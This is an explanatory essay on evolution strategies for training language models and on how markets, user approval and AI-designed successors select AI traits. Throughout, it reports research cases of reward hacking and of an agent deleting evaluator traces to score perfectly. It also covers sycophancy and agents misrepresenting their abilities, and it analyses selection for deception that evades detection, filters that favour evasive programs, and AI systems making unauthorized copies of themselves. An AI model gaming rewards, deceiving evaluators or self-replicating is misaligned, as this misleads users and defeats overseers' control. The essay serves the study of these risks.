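Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied evolution strategies to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion of them. In each iteration, the algorithm makes *N* = 30 copies of the current model and adds small random numbers to every weight of each copy. Each copy answers the training questions and gets an average reward $R_i$. The algorithm then discards the copies and moves the original model toward the random changes that did well and away from those that did badly:

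$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

The vector θ contains the model's weights. Copy *i* has weights θ + σε$_i$, where the entries of ε$_i$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ is typically 0.001, α sets the step size, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 30 rewards.

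This rule doesn't directly maximize the reward of the model itself. It maximizes the average reward over the whole cloud of altered models around it:

$$J(\theta) = \mathrm{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big]$$

To see this, write the average as a sum over all possible models, each with its reward times the probability that the cloud contains it. Moving the center θ changes only those probabilities. For normally distributed noise, the probability of the model at θ + σε changes at a relative rate of ε/σ. The direction of steepest increase is therefore

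$$\nabla J(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The update estimates this average from 30 samples. Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the expected direction because the noise averages zero. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ changes only the step's length.

The rule can also be read in terms of selection. For each weight, the average of $Z_i\varepsilon_i$ is approximately the correlation between the reward and the random change in that weight, so the rule moves the weight by about α times this correlation.

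### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly and reported that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. If the correct answer was "Red", any three-character string got full marks, whether or not it was correct.

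GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. It did so when the researchers used no penalty, or only a weak one, for moving away from the original model's behavior. They measured this distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. Stronger penalties prevented the exploit. Evolution strategies had no such penalty, yet the researchers saw no meaningless answers. These are the average results:

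| Method | Penalty coefficient | Reward | KL divergence | Exploit seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | – | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | – | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

The averages leave out the models that exploited the reward, so the first two rows make GRPO look better than it was. But each setting had only four runs. Even if evolution strategies produced the exploit in 30 percent of runs, there would be about a 6 percent chance of not seeing it in any of their eight runs in the table. The experiment also covers only one reward and one kind of exploit.

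Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the methods try new behavior differently. During GRPO training, the model picks each word at random according to its probability, so a rare exploit eventually turns up. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about 13 times in the 12,800 answers of one hint-experiment run. In their evolution strategies, each copy always writes the most probable next word, so an exploit receives no reward until a change in the weights makes some copy produce it.

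The other explanation is that an exploit may work only with very particular weights. Most models sampled around those weights would then score badly, so the average would be low. This resembles "survival of the flattest" in Avida, where mutation favored organisms whose altered copies still worked.

### When perturbation removes an exploit

An invented example shows what the explanation about the cloud requires. Honest behavior earns a reward of 1 and withstands any small change in the weights. An exploit earns 3, but its reward falls off like a bell curve of width *s* when the weights move in any of four independent directions. The average reward over a cloud centered on the exploit is

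$$3\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\right)^{2}.$$

| Width of the exploit | Average reward of the cloud |
|---|---|
| Half the noise scale | 0.12 |
| Equal to the noise scale | 0.75 |
| Twice the noise scale | 1.92 |
| Four times the noise scale | 2.66 |

Evolution strategies favor honest behavior over the two narrower exploits but not over the two wider ones. The comparison also depends on honest behavior being robust, which it may not be.

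Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that good solutions can be sensitive too. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. At first, some altered copies of the model did better than the original. Partway through training, this fraction fell to zero, and by the end a typical copy scored several standard deviations below the original. The model still kept improving.

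This is possible because the update uses only differences in reward between the copies. The model has so many weights that the random changes all have nearly the same total size, typically within 0.001 percent of each other. If the reward falls off equally in every direction, each copy loses the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes this loss. The remaining differences show which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the size of a normal update. This improved the model, but less than the weighted average of all 30 did.

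An exploit can therefore survive even if every altered copy of it scores worse. Noise moves the search away from the exploit only if it lowers the exploit's score more than the honest alternative's. The designers can't simply increase the noise until this happens. In the Sudoku experiments, too much noise made the ranking of the copies uninformative, while with too little, small irregularities in the reward hid the useful differences.

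Many exploits probably survive small changes to the weights, since copying a hint or writing longer answers for a judge that rewards length doesn't seem to require finely tuned weights. If nearly all the altered copies still copy hints, their average reward is almost as high as the original's. Evolution strategies should then favor copying whenever it gets more reward than the model's own answers, just as GRPO does.

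*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that a method that moves a model further from its starting behavior may reach larger errors in the evaluator, but may also move in directions where the evaluator is accurate. A small move can be enough to reach a nearby exploit. In one production system Wahi describes, changing the prompt to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

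*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes a hybrid method that trains without correct answers. It makes copies of a model with small changes to their weights, takes one answer from each, and rewards agreement with the majority. It then updates the model with a method similar to GRPO. The majority vote can reward a mistake, but usually only one that survives small changes in the weights.

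A more direct test would add the same noise to a GRPO-trained model that writes meaningless symbols and to an honest model that writes briefly. If the first model lost more reward, that would support the explanation, but if both lost about the same amount, the difference in how the methods try new answers would be a better explanation. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct evidence for the closely related idea that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

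### Later comparisons

Qiu and colleagues also found that evolution strategies did much better than reinforcement learning on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on four mathematical tasks with two small models. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight cases. Two models appear in both studies, and these are their accuracies on Countdown in percent:

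| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

The results differ most for GRPO, so the disagreement is mostly about how well GRPO can perform. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in software, settings or evaluation could explain it. A different GRPO setup might also exploit the reward more or less often, so the claim about exploits may depend on the setup too.

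*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights. After 100 iterations, evolution strategies were ahead on three of the four tasks. After 300, they were ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

The training efficiency of the two methods is also hard to compare. Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies usually needed less than a fifth as many training evaluations to match reinforcement learning. Abdi and colleagues found that the two methods needed a similar number of updates on every task except Countdown. Evolution strategies save memory because they don't calculate gradients, and they can use rewards that are hard to handle with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them for a reward that depends on both a model's direct answer and its separate answer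 about what it knows.

### Drift and forgetting

Evolution strategies also change traits unrelated to the reward. With only 30 copies, the random changes to an irrelevant weight will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.18 with the reward, positive or negative. The algorithm responds to this correlation as it would to a real effect, so it moves the weight anyway. These movements add up to a random walk, similar to genetic drift in small populations.

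If *d* is the number of weights and *T* the number of iterations, the expected distance from the starting model is about

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{T\,d}{N}}.$$

For the model that Hoy and colleagues trained, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The distances for GRPO were 1.0 and 1.8. Nearly all the movement under evolution strategies was therefore drift, and most of it had no effect on the trained tasks.

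But when Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn with evolution strategies, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. With GRPO it rose slightly, to 78.3. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the model's score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Evolution strategies also raised the model's accuracy in chemistry by about 6 points before it was trained on any chemistry questions. So changes that the reward didn't select can be useful as well as harmful.

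Abdi and colleagues found a larger loss of older abilities. They trained a model on Countdown with evolution strategies and tested it on HellaSwag, which measures everyday reasoning. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10 percent below its best value. When they trained with GRPO instead, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They studied only one model, and HellaSwag was their only test of older abilities.

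The losses can continue after the gains have stopped because the update rule divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This makes every step about equally long, even when the copies' rewards hardly differ. Once nothing useful is left to learn, the steps come almost entirely from chance correlations. Stopping early or using a larger population limits the damage, but halving the drift takes four times as many copies.

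These results also complicate the idea that a model is safer if it stays close to its starting weights. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning runs that exploited the reward changed the direction of their weight updates much more than clean runs did. Keeping the updates within the directions of a clean run delayed the exploits. Evolution strategies move the weights much further than GRPO does, yet they produced no exploit in the brevity experiment. The direction of a change seems to matter more than its size, although these experiments used different tasks and rewards.

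### Loopholes in simulated rules

Evolutionary search can also change only the prompt, not the model's weights. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on 72 simulated sets of rules. Some came from real regulations whose loopholes lawmakers later closed. The models tried to raise a score under these rules without being told to look for loopholes. In the evolutionary version, a language model mutated and combined prompts.

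With the same number of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered more of the known loopholes than prompt evolution did, and more of the strategies it found matched a known loophole. The two methods were almost equal on the first strategy each one found, but reinforcement learning pulled ahead as the search went on. This is likely because weight updates let the model build on earlier successes in ways that a new prompt can't. The evolved prompts produced strategies that sounded more harmful but were often less feasible.

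Language models simulated the consequences and judged the strategies, so the results depend partly on their judgment. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 sampled matches. The comparison provides little evidence about evolution strategies because the evolved prompts all ran on a model with fixed weights. Noise in the weights might have made a narrow loophole harder to keep exploiting, but a strategy that many slightly different models could carry out would have kept its advantage.

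## Selection by users, markets and AI designers

AI systems spread partly because users like them, customers pay for them, or companies give them computing power. Reinforcement learning needs a written reward, but these choices determine which systems get copied without anyone writing a fitness function. People can often judge only part of what they want from a system, so their choices can also favor systems that don't meet their goals.

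### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested which traits spread when agents live off their earnings. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, all agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Agents passed on only this prompt.

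An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt.

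The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rule either.

A control condition had no payments. Two random agents left each round, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts took their places. This measures what rewriting does without selection, the second term of the Price equation. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

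| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Founders with descendants at the end (of 20) | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because the model calculates much better when it writes out the steps, and doing so uses tokens. Late prompts in that market contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market contained "Double-check your calculations". Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use were correlated at 0.82. The drop in accuracy is thus a correlated response like those breeders calculate.

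Agents lost about the same amount in the two markets at the start. An agent in the accuracy market breaks even if it is right 80 percent of the time and loses 215 units per round if it is right 37 percent of the time. An agent in the token market breaks even if it writes 100 tokens and loses 209 units per round if it writes 309. The average agent in the last round of the token market still wrote 160 tokens and lost 60 units, so there was still pressure toward shorter answers when the runs ended.

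Selection may explain only part of the rise in the accuracy market, since accuracy also rose by 29 points without selection. That rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the model may tend to write more careful prompts whenever it rewrites one. However, this tendency had fewer chances to affect the accuracy market, which had about 18 replacements per run, compared with 50 in the control. In the token market, selection apparently had to overcome the same tendency, which makes the fall to 10 percent more convincing.

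The accuracy market rewarded the useful trait, but prices in the token market didn't depend on it. Pilgrim and colleagues didn't test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, but their averages allow a rough estimate. A typical agent from late in the accuracy market writes 283 more tokens per answer than its counterpart in the token market, and its error rate is 84 percentage points lower. If each token costs 1 unit and each detected error costs 500, the agent from the accuracy market earns more only if customers detect at least two thirds of the errors.

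The researchers expect inaccurate agents to do poorly where customers verify the work, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't. They also note that most real AI systems limit tokens or charge for them, so the pressure toward short answers may be common.

The experiment is far from a real market. It had no buyers who could leave, and the agents didn't trade with one another. The researchers wrote the payment and replacement rules, and they compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The experiment shows that a market can select against a trait nobody wanted to lose, but it used only one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't show how often real markets do this.

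### Approval as a score

Users who can't easily check an answer may judge it by how it sounds. Pilgrim and colleagues cite two studies of models trained for approval. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that optimizing for human approval makes language models sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of accuracy. El and Zou (2025) found that training models to compete for an audience's approval also increased their harmful behavior.

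In a third study they cite, by Ying and colleagues (2026), agents competing for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. But each agent rewrote its own instructions after reflecting on its results, so the study doesn't show that selection among agents spreads false claims.

An invented example shows how selection on approval can favor a worse product. One assistant answers 90 percent of questions correctly and admits that it doesn't know the rest. Another always sounds certain but is right only 70 percent of the time. Users dislike an admission of ignorance, and they like a confident answer unless they check it and find it wrong. If they check a fraction *c* of the answers, the candid assistant satisfies them 90 percent of the time, while the confident one satisfies them with a probability of

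$$1 - 0.3\,c.$$

The confident assistant wins whenever users check less than a third of its answers. If they check one in five, it satisfies them 94 percent of the time. If each assistant's share of users then grows in proportion to satisfaction, the confident one will rise from 5 to 50 percent of users in 68 rounds.

Users in this example choose freely, and none of them wants wrong answers. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the approval isn't noisy. The candid assistant would win if users checked more answers or valued an honest "I don't know".

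### When AI systems design their successors

Harris examines what happens when AI systems design their successors and people decide which designs get computing power. In the classical model of evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. If the number of possible types is finite, the population normally settles into a stable mix. A program that designs its successor can change everything in one generation, so Harris replaces mutation with an infinite tree of programs, in which a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

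Each program *m* proposes program *n* as its successor with a fixed probability $Q_{nm}$ that people can't control. They do control the program's fitness $f_m$, the amount of computing power they give its descendants. They can therefore refuse to run a design, but they can choose only among the designs that the programs propose.

Fitness does not always rise in this model. If every program proposes just one successor, slightly worse than itself, there are no alternatives to select from and fitness falls, possibly to zero. Fitness can also fall temporarily when a lineage has to pass through worse designs to reach better ones.

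What matters in the long run is the *lineage exponent*, a lineage's average growth factor over many generations:

$$g_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

$Z_n(s)$ is the size of program *n*'s lineage after *s* generations, if it starts at 1 and nothing limits its growth. The exponent is a geometric mean, so low-fitness generations lower it more than they would lower an arithmetic mean. Suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1, while another's is always 2.2. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.5, but its exponent is 2. After ten generations, the first lineage has grown 1,024-fold and the second 2,656-fold. A program's own score can therefore be a poor guide to its long-term success, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers also found.

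Harris's further results depend on increasingly strong assumptions. In the table, *f*\* is the highest fitness that the programs can reach or approach, and η is a fixed probability above zero.

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Fitness can fall, even to zero | The tree model alone |
| The long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η*f*\* | Each program has at least probability η of designing a successor as fit as itself or fitter |
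| Nearly all programs end up with a fitness close to *f*\* | *f*\* is finite, and each program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself |
| Average usefulness approaches the value expected at *f*\* | As in the row above, and expected usefulness depends continuously on fitness, with no sudden jumps or unlimited harm |
| Capability and deception both reach their maximum contribution to fitness | As in the third row, and the two contributions add up and pass on independently |

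The proof of the third result compares growth rates. Suppose *f*\* is 10 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with a fitness above 9.5 multiply by more than 9.5 in each generation. Programs with a fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. Fitter programs that aren't locked lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so they multiply by at most 9. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold between 9.5 and 10.

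Locking requires people to keep running copies of an old version of a program, not just save it, and the copies' fitness must never change. In a real market, a program that was excellent last year can lose its customers because a better one appears or their needs change. Another drawback of locking is that nearly the whole population ends up as copies that design nothing new.

A population of programs can be highly useful on average and still cause disaster. If a single bad program can do unlimited harm, a tiny share of such programs can outweigh everything the others contribute. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with zero fitness can also keep reappearing in large numbers, even with locking.

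### Selection for capability and deception

In the last row of the table, people allocate computing power partly by a program's real capability and partly by an impression that the program creates through deception. A program with capability *c* and deception strategy *d* has fitness

$$f(c,d) = f_C(c) + f_D(d).$$

Total fitness can approach its maximum only if the contributions from capability and deception both do. Suppose capability adds up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 2. The best honest programs then multiply by 8 per generation and the best deceptive ones by 10. After ten generations, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs has risen about ninefold, although both types are equally capable.

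Selection doesn't reduce capability here because the model treats capability and deception as independent. If programs had to divide limited effort between them, selection for deception could reduce capability. For example, if each unit of effort adds 1 to fitness when used for capability and 1.2 when used to impress the evaluator, selection will favor programs that put all their effort into impressing the evaluator. The result also holds only when deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch deception often enough and punish it, $f_D$ becomes negative and selection works against deception.

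Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still exploit the tests, he adds. The token market had no human judges, and its objective score drove accuracy down to 10 percent. Patches that deleted features passed GenProg's automatic tests. An objective test helps if it measures the goal better than people do, but an automatic test doesn't necessarily do that.

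These are mathematical results, and no experiment has tested them on self-designing systems. Programs in the model can't communicate or interact strategically, and they can't change their design strategy in response to the rest of the population. They also can't merge or reuse code from other lineages, although agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine already learn from other lineages.

### Breeders and ecosystems

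Researchers had been arguing about evolution outside the laboratory for several years before these two papers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI developers would favor selfish systems. Selection requires only variation, heredity, and differences in how much variants multiply, and he expected AI systems to meet all three conditions.

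The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection doesn't have to produce selfishness. Boudry repeated their central point in the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026): "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." Dogs, for example, also evolved, but people decided which of them bred. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "went feral", meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

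In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in PNAS. In their *breeder* scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In their *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

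Experiments support this for simple digital organisms. In Tierra, for example, self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time, and parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them. But Tierra's programs could copy themselves from the start and ran inside a closed simulation, so applying the result to AI agents on the open internet is an argument by analogy.

The three researchers expect humans to lose control more slowly in breeder scenarios. Farmers breed cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't affect whether people can control the herd. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could also help a system deceive people or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts this selection with animal breeding, which made domesticated species easier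 to control.

They also warn that any imperfect control selects for traits that help systems evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of ordinary runaway programs but only half of evasive ones. If one program in 100 is evasive at first, about one in three survivors will be evasive after a single round.

The release says that human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". But imperfect control can still be enough. If an uncontrolled program makes *R* copies per generation and the filter removes a fraction *p* of them, the lineage shrinks as long as

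$$R\,(1-p) < 1.$$

With two copies per generation, the filter has to catch more than half, and with 100 it has to catch more than 99 percent. Since software is easy to copy, the filter could have to be nearly perfect in practice, especially if new evasive types keep appearing.

### The domestication reply

Boudry answered in July with a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condenses his longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* In the essay, he argues that today's AI systems are under human selection throughout. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem, but Boudry objects that it is a breeding program because people chose its benchmarks. His description is correct, but human control over reproduction didn't stop one of the machine's agents from getting a perfect score by removing the traces its evaluator relied on.

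His opponents also argued that open models have many selectors, including hobbyists, platforms and criminals, so nobody controls the whole process. Boudry compares this to the time before modern breeding programs, when thousands of people bred crops and dogs for different purposes. He thinks this variety makes all AI systems less likely to evolve in the same direction.

Independent buyers can offset each other's preferences when those preferences differ. If half prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, their choices largely cancel out across the population. But if most of them pay by the token, or trust a confident tone, their choices add up even though nobody coordinates them, so having many independent buyers offers little protection against a mistake they all make.

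Boudry accepts that people may breed AI systems for harmful purposes, such as keeping users hooked. He compares such systems to cigarettes, whose harm comes from the companies' pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. The token market doesn't fit this division well. Its designers set a price on tokens, and no agent pursued its own interests, but accuracy still collapsed. The designers were not selecting for wrong answers in the way that breeders select for fluffy poodles.

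His example of chess programs is stronger against the claim that intelligence itself brings a desire for power. Developers have selected these programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs remain easy to control. But developers score them by whether they win, which is exactly what the developers want and is easy to verify. The example therefore doesn't show what happens when selection depends on people's impressions.

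Boudry also notes that developers retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception should reduce a model's chances of being copied. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Retraining selects against deception that developers detect. But if a deceptive trait gains 1 unit each time it goes unnoticed and loses 4 each time developers catch it, it still yields a net gain on average when they catch it less than 20 percent of the time. Repeated tests may then favor forms of deception that are harder to detect, as happened with the organisms in Avida that stopped replicating when Ofria tested them. Better test scores could therefore reflect either less deception or better concealment, and developers would need different tests to determine which.

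Boudry describes current AI systems as domesticated "to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". As he says, control over their reproduction has made them obliging, but we would also expect sycophancy if people select partly on whether an answer pleases them.

### The exchange over appearance and intent

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even when humans breed AI systems, the process can go wrong because evaluation will be "phenotypic". Evaluators will see what a complex system does in tests but not everything it could do, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures.

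A system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a failure. At a million uses a day, it would fail about 100 times a day. Evaluators can learn more by searching for situations that provoke failures, but only if they think of the right ones.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that selection will probably be phenotypic and that this carries some risk, but he notes that animal breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes. This weakens the claim that such selection must lead to a loss of control. It doesn't answer the concern about rare failures, because a widely deployed AI system could fail in many places on the same day, which a single farm animal can't.

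The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues write that deception, whether it comes from evolution or training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them reproduce. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives. In his view, it only imitates deceptive text written by people, as it can imitate a lover.

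His distinction matters more for predictions about AI systems that plot to take power than for whether misleading answers spread. If raters prefer such answers, training makes them more common, even if the model has no interests. Similarly, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that inherit a probability of acting in an aligned or a self-directed way. Selection depends on how these actions affect reproduction, and the systems don't need to reason about their own survival. The paper cautions that human organizations may determine much of the selection in practice, and that several of the model's quantities are hard to estimate.

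Müller and colleagues argue that an ecosystem could arise soon. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this behavior. The experiments show that some systems can replicate, but an ecosystem would also need inherited differences that affect which copies multiply.

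Boudry thinks that feral AIs will probably appear eventually, by accident or through malicious release. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. The analogy may not hold if the AIs can redesign themselves faster than defenders respond. Like Müller and colleagues, Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible, while Boudry objects that such caution does harm of its own, as with opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

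In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the agent system around a model as well as the model itself. Judging by the market experiment, such an assessment could measure how closely new agents resemble their parents, which traits are associated with being copied, and how much copying changes those traits without selection. In a real market, the assessors would also need to know whether customers check the work they pay for.
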